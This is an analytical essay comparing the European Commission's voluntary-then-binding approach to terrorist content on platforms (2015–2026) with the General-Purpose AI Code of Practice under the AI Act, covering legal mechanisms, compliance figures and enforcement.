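# The European Commission's pressure on platforms over terrorist content compared with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

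## The two episodes and the terms needed to compare them

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU). Twice since 2015 it has asked technology companies to make voluntary commitments in a field where it also wanted binding rules. From 2015 to 2018 it pressed internet platforms to remove terrorist content and said it would propose a law if they did too little. In 2024 and 2025 it organised the writing of a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The binding law, the AI Act, had passed by then, and the code offered companies a way to show that they complied with it.

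The platform episode began with promises, which were followed by a binding law that has now been in force for several years. The AI episode is much younger, and the Commission could not fine a developer under the relevant rules until August 2026. The platforms' conduct may therefore help predict how AI developers will treat their commitments. It is less clear how much it would help, because a company that hopes to avert a law may behave differently from one that already has to obey one.

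### What the Commission can do alone

With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose EU laws, a power that the European Commission's *Law-making process* calls the "right of initiative". For a proposal to become law, the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, must agree on a common text. The Commission makes a legislative threat when it publicly states that it will propose a binding law if voluntary action falls short. Such a threat is only as credible as the prospect that Parliament and the Council will pass the law.

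The European Commission can issue a recommendation without anyone else's consent. According to its *Types of EU law*, a recommendation suggests a line of action and imposes no legal obligation. It can still provide the basis for a later law. In March 2018 the Commission recommended a set of measures against terrorist content, and most of the core provisions of the law it proposed six months later came from that list.

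Implementing acts lie somewhere in between. They are binding, detailed rules that the Commission may adopt only where an existing law authorises it to. For the more important ones, a committee with one representative from each member state votes first. According to the European Commission's *Comitology*, a qualified majority against the draft (55% of the countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population) stops it, unless a second committee of more senior representatives can be persuaded to allow it. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission may still adopt it.

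The Commission had a much more readily available fallback in the AI episode than in the terrorist content episode. In 2017, its fallback was a new law, which Parliament and the Council might have delayed or rewritten. In 2025, the AI Act let the Commission write "common rules" for AI developers by implementing act if no adequate code was ready.

### The platform episode

In 2015 the Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, a voluntary meeting of interior ministers, Commission officials and internet companies. That year Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a unit to search for terrorist content and refer it to the platforms hosting it. The platforms then decided whether to remove it. On 28 September 2017 the Commission published a policy paper on illegal content, which put great emphasis on terrorist material, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom's *Tackling Illegal Content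 Online*. The Commission also set the companies a deadline that year. In March 2018 it issued a recommendation that platforms deal with referrals within one hour as a general rule. In September 2018 it stopped relying on voluntary action and proposed a law. According to *The European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, an article published soon afterwards, the draft allowed national authorities to order a platform to remove content within an hour, and a platform that systematically failed to obey risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover. Parliament and the Council adopted an amended version in 2021 as Regulation (EU) 2021/784, the Terrorist Content Regulation.

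### The AI episode and its vocabulary

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems in particular uses, but its Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. A language model that translates, drafts letters and writes software fits this definition. The definition excludes a program that can only read X-rays, as well as any model that its developer is still using for research and has not yet put on the market.

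A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model openly, including its internal parameters, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model belongs to the most capable class.

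Models in that class are systemic-risk models, and their providers must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers that come with high capability, such as those to public health or public security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). In its questions and answers, the European Commission put the cost of training on that scale at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate, and said that only a handful of companies did it.

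The AI Office, which supervises providers, is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under Article 3, any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, but national authorities issue the orders under the Terrorist Content Regulation.

Two more terms, "harmonised standard" and "presumption of conformity", come from EU product law. Legal duties are often vague, such as a duty to provide a "sufficiently detailed summary", and companies want to know what will satisfy the regulator. The usual solution is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to meet the duties the standard covers unless someone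 shows otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the company must still obey the law, but can point to a method that others have already examined instead of defending its own approach in detail.

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, following a harmonised standard can give a company a presumption of conformity, but following a code of practice cannot. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a specialist commentary written while the code was still being drafted, mistakenly stated that signatories of an adequate code could use their adherence as a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, settles the point by stating that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same regulation removed the Commission's power to give a code "general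 validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The AI Act had never defined how that status would affect companies that had not signed the code. Signatories may still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code) began in September 2024. The AI Office ran the process, but independent experts wrote the text, including a law professor whose role is described in Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. The code was published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, published their adequacy assessment, a finding that the code covers the legal duties it is meant to help companies meet. Those duties applied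 from 2 August 2025 (DLA Piper). Enforcement followed in 2026 for new models, with 2027 as the date for models already on the market. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists more than twenty companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Three kinds of voluntary commitment

Both episodes involved commitments that the Commission called voluntary, and the word covers at least three arrangements.

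A company's commitment is purely voluntary when neither a law nor the announced prospect of one backs it. If the company breaks the commitment, it may lose only some reputation or the goodwill of officials. Europol's early referrals came close to this, since platforms judged the referrals against their own terms of service. Purely voluntary commitments are probably rare when a government asks for them. The 2018 draft law still described the platforms' handling of referrals as "voluntary consideration", though it required them to assess each referral as a priority and set penalties for doing it badly. *The European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* fairly objects that such consideration is mandatory.

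A commitment made under legislative threat is different because keeping it can help the company avoid a law, delay it, or make it milder. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the law looks. By 2018 an EU law looked likely. Germany had passed its own statute on removing illegal content in June 2017, EU heads of government asked the Commission for a proposal in June 2018, and France and Germany strongly supported the draft when it came.

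The GPAI Code belongs to a third category, the compliance code: the law already exists, and the code is one accepted way for a company to show that it complies. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes it as a non-binding document that guides providers on how to carry out their obligations. A provider that does not sign has the same obligations as a signatory, but Article 53 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. By contrast, a platform that ignored the EU Internet Forum in 2016 broke no EU rule by doing so.

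The EU has been moving towards compliance codes for some time. It had a code of conduct on hate speech in 2016 and a code on disinformation in 2018, which critics faulted for its lack of enforcement. A stronger disinformation code followed in 2022, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, then gave such codes a place in legislation. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025), a policy brief on that Act, warns that formally voluntary instruments inside a binding framework can have legal consequences in practice, and that the line between cooperation and obligation is not very clear. The same uncertainty applies to the GPAI Code.

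### What to compare

Some of the companies are the same in both episodes. VOX-Pol's *Negotiating Responses to Online Terrorism Threats in the EU* (2025) analyses how European authorities dealt with Facebook, Google (as the owner of YouTube) and Twitter. Google signed the GPAI Code. Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI models but is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Twitter, now X, merged with xAI in 2025. But Anthropic and Mistral did not exist in 2018, and OpenAI was then a research laboratory without a platform. For these three companies, the earlier record is a weaker basis for prediction than a firm's own past would be, because it can only suggest how firms in general respond to a given kind of pressure.

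The comparison depends on four things, the first of which is what the Commission asked for. It asked platforms for a discrete act, the removal of a given post, and later asked them to do this within an hour. Through the GPAI Code, it asks companies for documents, policies and a continuing process of risk management. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a video is still online, but whether a company has properly assessed a model's risks is a matter of judgement on which two competent reviewers might disagree.

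Until 2018, the Commission backed its request to platforms with the prospect of a law, whereas the GPAI Code is backed by duties already in force. Breaching those duties can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, and the Commission may take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

A signatory is a company that has signed a voluntary code, and a holdout is a company within the code's intended reach that has declined all or part of it. xAI is both, because it signed only part of the GPAI Code. Holdouts from that code are still subject to the AI Act, which a company can avoid only by keeping its models off the EU market. Platforms had more freedom to stay out before 2021. The 2018 draft regulation would have ended that freedom for any company that hosted users' content and offered services in the EU, wherever it had its headquarters.

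The last point of comparison is how outsiders could check what companies did. The Commission reported more than 50,000 referral decisions across over 80 platforms between 2015 and 2018, but this figure measures the authorities' activity rather than the companies' response. Even a count of removals would be ambiguous, because some removals are mistakes. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), finds risks of over-removal and a disproportionate effect on Muslims and Arabic speakers. For AI developers, access to evidence is the difficulty. The AI Office can send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, but Article 53 makes what it obtains under that article confidential. The public sees only the summary of training content and whatever else a company chooses to publish, so the evidence on how AI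 developers behave is thinner than the evidence on platforms, and more of it comes from the developers themselves.

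## Terrorist content, 2015 to 2018: voluntary commitments under a deadline

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the draft law of September 2018, the companies that worked with the EU Internet Forum agreed to answer Europol's referrals "in the shortest time possible", give the authorities a point of contact and report back on what they had done. Since the wording set no time limit, an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken its promise.

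### From a request to a deadline

By the Forum's second ministerial meeting, in December 2016, Europol had referred nearly 20,000 items to more than 50 platforms, according to the European Commission's press release *EU Internet Forum*. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube responded at that meeting with a plan for a shared database of hashes, which are short codes that software computes from images or videos to identify them. If Facebook removes a video and adds its hash, YouTube's software can recognise a copy when a user uploads it. YouTube then decides under its own policies whether to remove the copy, so the companies could cooperate without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. The method only finds copies of material that somebody has already identified.

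In June 2017 the EU's heads of government said they expected the industry to build better automatic detection tools, and that EU legislation should follow "if necessary". Three months later, in its policy paper *Tackling Illegal Content Online*, the Commission promised to monitor the platforms' progress and to finish assessing the case for a law by May 2018.

Dimitris Avramopoulos, the commissioner for home affairs, repeated the deadline to the companies at the Forum's third ministerial meeting on 6 December 2017. Avramopoulos (2017), in *Fighting terrorism online*, told them that the Commission would decide "at the latest by May next year" whether further measures, including legislation, were necessary. He said he preferred voluntary cooperation and was confident that it would make a law unnecessary.

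The companies knew when the Commission would judge their progress, but nobody told them how much would be enough to avert a law. Julian King, the commissioner for security, said only that officials would analyse whether their progress went "far enough and fast enough", according to the European Commission's *Fighting Terrorism Online*. Fortune's *Google, Facebook Should Do More to Remove Extremist Content* (2017), a Reuters story, reported that a progress report presented by Forum members that day encouraged companies to find and remove terrorist content within one to two hours of upload, where this was technically feasible. Avramopoulos spoke of "a few hours" for referrals. In January 2018 the Commission was still working on indicators to measure progress, according to Agence Europe's *Avramopoulos says it is urgent to combat online terrorist propaganda*.

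### The one-hour demand

In January 2018 several commissioners met the platforms again. They praised the companies for devoting more resources to removal, but said that hundreds of thousands of illegal items were still online, according to the European Commission's *Removing illegal content online*. On 1 March the Commission recommended that companies remove terrorist content within an hour of referral. This deadline was stricter than anything national governments were asking for at the time. Telecompaper's *European Commission calls for 1-hour takedown of terrorist content online* (2018) compared it with the 24 hours in Germany's new law and the two hours that the British government wanted.

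The recommendation also asked for reports on terrorist content within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Recommendation on the Handling of illegal Internet Content*. *EU piles pressure on internet giants to remove extremist content*, an article on the Counter Extremism Project's website, presented this as an ultimatum. In its account, the companies had three months to show that they were removing content faster or face legislation. The Project, a campaign group, welcomed the recommendation but thought it did too little to spread automated tools or stop users from re-uploading removed material.

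The Commission justified the one-hour limit by the speed at which propaganda spreads. British government research found that people shared a third of all links to Daesh (Islamic State) propaganda within an hour of its release, and three quarters within four hours. This is a stronger argument for removing content soon after upload than for a deadline that starts at referral. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that officials might need hours or days to find an item, and by then most of the sharing would be over. Only automatic detection by the companies could catch items within the first hour, which is why the Commission asked for that as well.

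The Commission missed its own deadline. Its *Fifteenth Progress Report towards an effective and genuine Security Union* (13 June 2018) shows that it was still assessing whether it needed a law, and it proposed one in September.

### Removal without a court order

Critics objected that referrals, though not legally binding, pressured companies to delete speech that no court had found illegal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued in *European Commission Publishes Assessment on Takedown of Illegal Content* that a one-hour limit gives companies a reason to remove everything that anyone reports. It also argued that the recommendation conflicted with the e-Commerce Directive, the EU law under which hosts are generally not liable for illegal content until they know about it.

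CCIA represents companies that wanted to avoid regulation, but academics without that interest made a similar point in the Commission's public consultation. They wrote that a company risks legal and financial trouble if it ignores a notice, but little more than occasional bad press if it ignores a user's complaint about a wrongful removal. The few companies that published figures on such complaints reported fewer than a hundred a year.

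The Commission replied in *Tackling Illegal Content Online* that platforms should be able to act quickly without a court order, especially when the police have identified the material, provided that they also protect users' right to a remedy. A practical reason was that, in most member states that had reported their rules, authorities could order removal only as part of a criminal procedure, and some of those laws gave companies 24 or 48 hours to comply.

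The promised safeguards for users were weakest for terrorist content. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on measures to effectively tackle illegal content online* (2018) sets out the general principle that a platform should tell users when it removes their material and let them contest the decision, but it makes an exception for manifestly illegal content connected with serious crimes such as terrorism. The Forum had no procedure for contesting removals of terrorist propaganda either. The Recommendation's exception is reasonable if someone has reliably established that the material is illegal, but the platform makes that judgement itself, often with software. Journalists had already reported that detection software mistook footage from conflict areas for terrorist content, and according to the impact assessment, no independent checks of the companies' accuracy claims were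 available.

Police forces worried instead that fast deletion could interfere with investigations, since a suspect's posts may be evidence. All the member states that answered the Commission's questionnaire on terrorism said it could.

### What the companies delivered

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Europol could track what happened to its own referrals, but nobody outside the platforms could measure how much terrorist material they held. In 2017 the four companies that founded the hash database also set up an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its first-year update, *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2018), gives the later database figures below.

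| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in the shared database | 40,000 (December 2017) | 88,000 (June 2018) | GIFCT |
| Companies using the database | 4 (2017) | 13 (June 2018) | GIFCT |
| Share of YouTube's removed extremist videos that software had flagged | 75% ("a few months" earlier) | 98% (December 2017) | Google |
| Share of Europol's referrals that platforms removed | 89% (last quarter of 2017) | 61% (first quarter of 2018) | Europol |

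The database grew, but the number of hashes shows only how much the companies added, not how many copies they found and deleted. Some companies gave the Commission their first figures on this in 2018, but the Commission still wanted more detailed and systematic ones.

The percentages for automatic detection are less impressive than they sound. Avramopoulos told the December 2017 meeting that "automated removals" had reached 99% at Facebook, 98% at YouTube and 95% at Twitter. Facebook itself claimed only that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed, it had detected 99% before any user flagged it. If a site holds 1,000 terrorist posts and deletes 100, of which its software found 99 and a user reported one, it can report 99% although 900 posts are still online. Fortune pointed out that Facebook had not said how many items it was removing. Facebook later reported acting on 1.9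 million items in the first quarter of 2018, which shows a large effort but not how much terrorist content was on the site.

Facebook also reported that once it knew of a piece of terrorist content, it removed 83% of later copies within an hour of upload, a figure closer to what the Commission was asking for. Twitter said it removed 300,000 accounts in the first half of 2017, three quarters of them before they had posted anything.

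The removal rate for referrals fell from 89% to 61%, mostly because Europol referred more material to small and little-known companies in early 2018. Companies that had worked with the referral units for years still removed between 90% and 100% in most cases, and the four largest participants removed at least 96%.

Even among participants, most companies, large and small, did not remove referred content within an hour. A few, which the Commission did not name, improved a great deal. One went from removing none of it within the hour to removing 66%, and another went from 8% to 52%. Five companies said they could remove material within an hour when their own systems found it, and three of these said they needed no more than a minute. Only one company told the authorities when it had received each referral, when it had acted and what it had done.

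### Who took part and who stayed away

Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, Snap, WordPress, the text-sharing site Justpaste.it and the social app Yellow attended the December 2017 meeting. The Commission also worked with the Internet Archive and SoundCloud. After the March 2018 recommendation it added Telegram, Dropbox, Mega, Userscloud and Baaz to its list of participating services, which brought the number it had approached through the Forum to about 20.

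Europol had identified more than 150 companies that hosted terrorist content. The Commission had contact details for only 33 of them, and 14 of those answered its requests for data in 2018. Some companies may never have heard of the Forum, and others probably knew of it and chose not to reply.

Most of the absent companies were small. More than half of the companies on Europol's list offered file storage or sharing, typically with an audience of around 20,000 views a month. As the large platforms improved, Daesh's supporters moved their material to smaller services. The share of Europol's referrals that went to micro, small or unregistered companies rose from 7% in 2015 to 68% in 2018. British government analysts tracked links to Daesh propaganda on the 20 most affected services. Between the second quarter of 2017 and early 2018, the four worst affected cut the number of links they hosted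 by about 80%, while the total on the other 16 barely fell.

Because no rule required companies to take part, those that stayed out lost very little at the time. They went without the shared tools and the working relationship with Europol, but they also drew less press attention than YouTube or Facebook. Joining could be expensive. One small European cloud company told the Commission that it had put the equivalent of half its staff into a moderation system, found no illegal content and had to move the people back to other work. For a file-sharing site with a handful of employees, ignoring the Commission was probably cheaper.

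The Commission's later draft law applied even to companies that had cooperated. The Commission also decided against exempting small companies, because terrorists were increasingly using their services. Since a company could not avoid the law by cooperating on its own, the threat of legislation gave it less reason to cooperate.

### Did the threat cause the improvement?

Matt Brittin of Google said the Forum had played a vital role in driving collaboration, and Avramopoulos regularly presented the database and the automated tools as its results. Both sides had an interest in crediting the Forum, and the timing gives their claims only mixed support.

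Some of the improvement began before there was a deadline or even a Forum. Twitter suspended more than 360,000 accounts for promoting terrorism between mid-2015 and December 2016. The four companies announced their database nine months before the Commission set its May 2018 deadline. Fortune's *The EU Is Warning American Tech Giants to Crack Down on Hate Speech Now* (2016) reported that the Commission was warning the same four that month that it could legislate on hate speech, so they may already have felt threatened. But that was a more general worry about regulation than the specific threat of 2017.

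YouTube's rise from 75% to 98% fits the deadline better because it took place during 2017, but other possible causes date from about the same time. Europol counted 205 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the EU that year, which killed 68 people. Fortune attributed the companies' extra spending to political pressure from European governments, particularly those whose countries had suffered attacks. Germany's new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2018. Advertisers also withdrew from some platforms after reports of terrorist or other illegal content there, which directly reduced those platforms' revenue. The largest companies faced all of these pressures within about a year, and no available figures separate their effects.

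The national laws also made the Commission's threat more effective. The companies that answered its questionnaire on terrorist content all feared having to follow different rules in each of the 28 member states. Cooperating with the Commission might avert an EU law and weaken the case for more national ones.

There was also less material to remove. Daesh's official media produced about 1,200 items a month from 2015 to early 2017, but output fell to about 300 a month at one point in late 2017 as the group lost territory in Syria and Iraq. Of the 18 member states that reported a trend to the Commission, 12 said the amount of terrorist content online had fallen. They attributed the fall to Daesh's losses and to the work of the large companies and the police referral units.

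Large and small companies faced the same prospect of an EU law but responded very differently. The companies that improved most were also under pressure from advertisers, journalists and national politicians, and had the money to build detection software. The threat of a law alone was evidently not enough to make the rest act. The comparison is limited because many small companies lacked the means to respond, and some may not have known about the threat.

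The companies' choice of targets also suggests that they were responding to public alarm. The Commission's request covered terrorist content in general, but Daesh was the group in the headlines. VOX-Pol researchers found that between January 2017 and March 2018 Twitter left 77% of accounts supporting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian jihadist group, unsuspended, compared with 6% of accounts supporting Daesh.

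The best evidence that the threat of legislation worked comes from the months after March 2018, when the Commission had made a precise demand and would soon decide whether to legislate. New services began to take part, and companies that had never dealt with the Forum sent in data. The database more than doubled in size in the six months to June. Pressure from the Commission is a good explanation for the reporting, since advertisers and the public had not asked for it. But sending a report takes much less work than removing content around the clock, and 19 of the 33 companies did not send one. The threat probably sped up work that the large platforms already had reason to do and made them more willing to report on it, but it is much harder to credit it with the detection systems themselves.

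### Praise, and a law anyway

The Commission praised the platforms' voluntary efforts both before and after it stopped relying on them. When it issued the recommendation in March 2018, its vice-president Andrus Ansip said the platforms' record removals showed that self-regulation could work, according to AFP's *Remove 'terror content' within an hour, EU tells web firms* (2018). Six months later, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2018* (2018) announced the draft law, saying that voluntary efforts had "brought positive results" but that "overall progress has not been sufficient".

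These statements are compatible, because most of the praise concerned companies that took part, while the complaint was mainly about how few did. Avramopoulos made the distinction explicit at the Forum's next meeting, in December 2018. In *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the 4th Ministerial EU Internet Forum*, Avramopoulos (2018) said that the companies in the room were ready to remove content within an hour, and that the Commission had proposed the law for "the companies that are not here". He was too generous to his audience, since the impact assessment had found three months earlier that most companies, whatever their size, were not removing referred content within an hour.

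The Commission had considered a middle course, a written code of conduct with specific time limits for removal. It had used a code with a 24-hour target for hate speech and was pleased with the results. It rejected a code for terrorist content because this would still depend on companies' promises and would reach only a small fraction of the services affected. The second reason is stronger, because a code would not have made unresponsive file-sharing sites reply to emails, though it could have given Facebook or YouTube a clear standard to meet.

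Some questioned whether a law was urgently needed. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, reviewed a draft in July 2018 and found that it did not clearly establish an urgent need to act at EU level. The board gave a positive opinion with reservations, and officials rewrote the text to concentrate on terrorist content. On the day of the proposal, a joint press release listed by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, called it "an EU election tactic". Some member states wanted binding rules, while others wanted more time to see what the voluntary measures achieved.

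Krasenberg (2019), in *EU Policy*, describes the Forum's results as mixed and writes that the technology companies, like the Commission, had rejected continuing the voluntary approach because they found it insufficient. But in 2018, hosting companies told the Commission that voluntary cooperation had produced good results and that further regulation would not help. Some may have changed their minds after March 2019, when a gunman's live video of his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, spread quickly online.

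## Platforms, 2018 to 2026: a binding regulation and codes tied to law

When the Commission proposed a binding law on 12 September 2018, its main argument was that the Forum had reached too few companies. The Forum had approached about 20 services, while the Commission estimated in its impact assessment that more than 10,500 companies in Europe hosted content for users, over 90% of them small or medium-sized. The Commission argued that voluntary cooperation did not spread good practice to the services terrorist groups were using at any given time, and that those services disclosed too little about what they did.

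In consultations in 2010, 2012 and 2016, most hosting companies wanted more legal certainty and common procedures for handling notices of illegal content. But by 2018, when a specific law was in prospect, they preferred to keep voluntary measures or to have narrow rules on terrorist content alone. Some national police authorities also wanted the industry to continue taking the lead, according to *The European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, but most of the member states worst affected by terrorism called for a law.

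The Commission still supported voluntary commitments in other fields. In the same impact assessment, it praised the 2016 hate-speech code, under which companies were removing 70% of the content reported to them, and planned to bring in more companies. It also called a new law on child sexual abuse material premature, because the Commission was still collecting evidence. It made an exception for terrorist content, which it justified partly by urgency.

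### What became law

Parliament and the Council adopted the Terrorist Content Regulation on 29 April 2021, more than two and a half years after the Commission proposed it. It applied from 7 June 2022, almost four years after the proposal.

The main instrument of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is the removal order. An authority in any member state can order a hosting company to remove an item, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. The authority must give the exact web address and explain why the item is terrorist content. Except in an emergency, it must also explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending that company a first order. If a company cannot comply for technical reasons beyond its control, or because the order contains obvious errors, the hour starts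 only once the problem is resolved.

A company or user who objects to a removal order can challenge it in court in the country that issued it. If the order came from another member state, they can also ask the authority in the company's home country to review it. That authority can cancel the order if it seriously or manifestly violates the Regulation or fundamental rights. Material published for journalism, education, art or research does not count as terrorist content.

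The Regulation differs in several ways from what the Commission had asked for in 2018.

| Matter | Recommendation, March 2018 | Draft law, September 2018 | Regulation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour limit | After a referral, as a general rule | After a removal order | After a removal order |
| Referrals | Companies asked to assess them, normally within the hour | Companies had to assess them as a priority or risk a penalty | Companies remain free to decide |
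| Automated detection | Requested | Authorities could impose measures, including automated tools | Authorities cannot require automated tools |
| Fines for systematic failure to obey orders | None | Up to 4% of worldwide yearly turnover | Up to 4% of turnover |

The one-hour limit became binding only for formal orders, so on referrals the law requires less of companies than the voluntary request did. The legislators also dropped the draft's penalties for mishandling referrals. They did not require companies to use detection software, a duty some companies had resisted, even though the Commission had valued such software most in its work with the large platforms.

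A company has further duties if the authority in its home country finds that its service is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because the company has received at least two final removal orders in 12 months. It must take measures to protect the service, report them within three months, and then report every year. The company chooses the measures, which may include more staff, better tools for users to report content, or automated detection. If these prove inadequate, the authority can demand more, but it cannot prescribe a particular method or require the company to monitor everything users upload.

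Member states set the penalties. According to the Council of the EU's *EU rules to fight terrorist content online*, systematic breaches can cost a platform up to 4% of its turnover. For lesser breaches, an authority can issue just a warning, and it must consider the company's size and resources.

The Regulation covers any company, wherever it is based, that offers a hosting service in the EU and makes users' material available to the public. Email, private messaging and some underlying internet services fall outside it. A company without an establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, and any member state may penalise it if it does not. The Regulation therefore imposed legal duties even on a file-sharing site that had ignored the Forum's emails and agreed to nothing.

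### Slow governments

Governments caused the first delays. Only a designated authority can issue a removal order, and many member states had not designated one when the Regulation began to apply. On 26 January 2023 the Commission opened infringement proceedings, its procedure against member states that break EU law, against 22 of the 27. By the end of that year, 23 member states had designated an authority and the Commission had closed 11 of the cases. These figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024).

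Spain issued the first two orders on 24 April 2023, more than ten months after the Regulation began to apply. One concerned a document on Telegram that glorified right-wing terrorist attacks, and the other concerned an Islamic State video on the Internet Archive. Both services removed the material within an hour, although neither had a legal representative in the EU at the time.

The Commission also missed its deadlines. Its report on the Regulation was due to Parliament and the Council by 7 June 2023 but arrived on 14 February 2024, a delay of more than eight months that EDRi (2024) pointed out in its submission to the evaluation. The Commission blamed late information from governments and companies, and said it had also wanted to include PERCI, Europol's platform for sending orders and referrals, launched in July 2023. The full evaluation was due within three years of the Regulation's entry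 into force in 2021 but did not appear until November 2026.

### What the orders achieved

By the end of 2023 the Commission knew of 349 removal orders. Germany had sent 249 of them, all after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October and mostly to Telegram. Spain had sent 62, France 26, Austria eight, and Romania and Czechia two each. The other 21 member states had reported none.

These orders went to 13 companies. Seven were not on the Commission's 2018 list of services working with the Forum: TikTok, Jumpshare, Krakenfiles, Top4Top, Catbox, Data Room and FlokiNET. Several of these are small file-sharing or hosting services, the kind that had been hardest to bring in voluntarily. The other six, including Meta, X, Telegram and Justpaste.it, had dealt with the Forum before. In its first eighteen months, the Regulation thus reached some new companies, but only a few of the more than 150 that Europol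 had identified by 2018 as hosting terrorist content.

Companies met the one-hour deadline in 339 of the 349 cases, or about 97%. A single company, which the Commission did not name, missed it in the other ten. In 2018, most companies working with the Forum had not acted on referrals within an hour. However, orders were more precise than referrals and far fewer, so a company could comply with every order without having a fast system for anything else.

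The German cases in October 2023 are a better test of what legal force adds. The police first sent companies referrals about Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad propaganda, and the companies did not act on them. The police then issued 27 orders on three days, and the companies blocked the content in the EU as the Regulation required. The authority and the material were the same, so the legal obligation is the most plausible reason for the different response. But there were few orders, and they came during intense public attention to the war.

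Member states issued more than 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content between July 2023 and October 2026, and as of April 2025 companies had taken down the content in 92% of cases. These figures come from the Commission's evaluation, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). The Commission concluded that the rules had proved effective against terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), a news agency report in an Emirati newspaper.

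The earlier 97% counted orders that companies obeyed in time, while the later 92% counts removals, apparently at any speed, so the difference does not show that compliance had worsened since 2023. Under the voluntary system, the four biggest participating platforms had removed a larger share, at least 96% of what Europol referred to them. Authorities may now reserve orders for urgent cases and for companies that ignore referrals, which would make a high rate harder to achieve. The 92% is well above the overall removal rate for referrals in early 2018, which was 61% when Europol was turning to smaller companies.

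Authorities still sent almost 190,000 referrals over the same period from July 2023, about 56 for every removal order. The monthly average after 2023 was roughly twice that of PERCI's first six months. Most requests to remove terrorist content are therefore still legally voluntary, but a company that ignores one now knows that an order may follow. The Commission reported in 2024 that companies had become more responsive to referrals since the Regulation began to apply. It gave no percentage, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the German cases show how the threat of an order works in practice.

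### Services found to be exposed

The duties for exposed services came into use more slowly. By the end of 2023 no authority had found any service to be exposed, even though Telegram had received many orders. An order counts towards the threshold of two only once it is final, meaning that the time for an appeal has passed or a court has upheld the order. The authority in the company's home country then decides whether the service is exposed. In November 2024 Ireland's media regulator found that TikTok, X and Meta's Instagram were exposed. Many American platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the regulator's findings covered some of the largest services.

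The resulting measures need not be ambitious. X's *TERREG Report 2025* gives as examples its terms of use, its ban on terrorist and violent content, and its tools for users to report such content. One would expect a platform of X's size to have all of these without a special law. X may have done more, but because the Regulation lets companies choose their measures, they can present existing practice as compliance.

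FRISCO, an EU-funded project that helps small companies comply with the Regulation, surveyed 48 European hosting companies up to May 2023. The micro and small ones tended to know very little about the Regulation, and many had nobody on duty at night to meet a one-hour deadline. More than half of all the companies surveyed did not moderate users' content and said they had never come across terrorist material. Unlike the Forum, the Regulation applies to such companies automatically, but that does not mean they know how to handle an order that arrives at night.

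Although Meta was well resourced, it made the system awkward to use by accepting orders through a web form instead of giving authorities a direct contact. Spain complained that authorities could not use the form to send the advance information required before a first order, or to copy in the authority of Meta's home country at the same time. The form made one of the Regulation's safeguards harder to apply.

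Those safeguards had hardly been tested by the end of 2023. The Commission reported that no company had challenged an order in court and nobody had asked a home authority to review one, so it could not tell whether the national appeal procedures were effective. The orders may have been sound, or companies may have had little reason to spend money defending a single post. In January 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that the rules were difficult to interpret, that they risked over-removal, and that far-right content often received less scrutiny.

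The Regulation gave authorities a way to make an unwilling company remove a known item quickly, which the Forum could not do. The evidence on how much terrorist content remains online is much weaker, because a count of orders does not cover material that no authority has found. In 2024 the Commission judged that the Regulation had helped to limit the spread of such content, but it relied on information from governments, Europol and the companies, and had no measurement of the total before and after.

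### The hate-speech code

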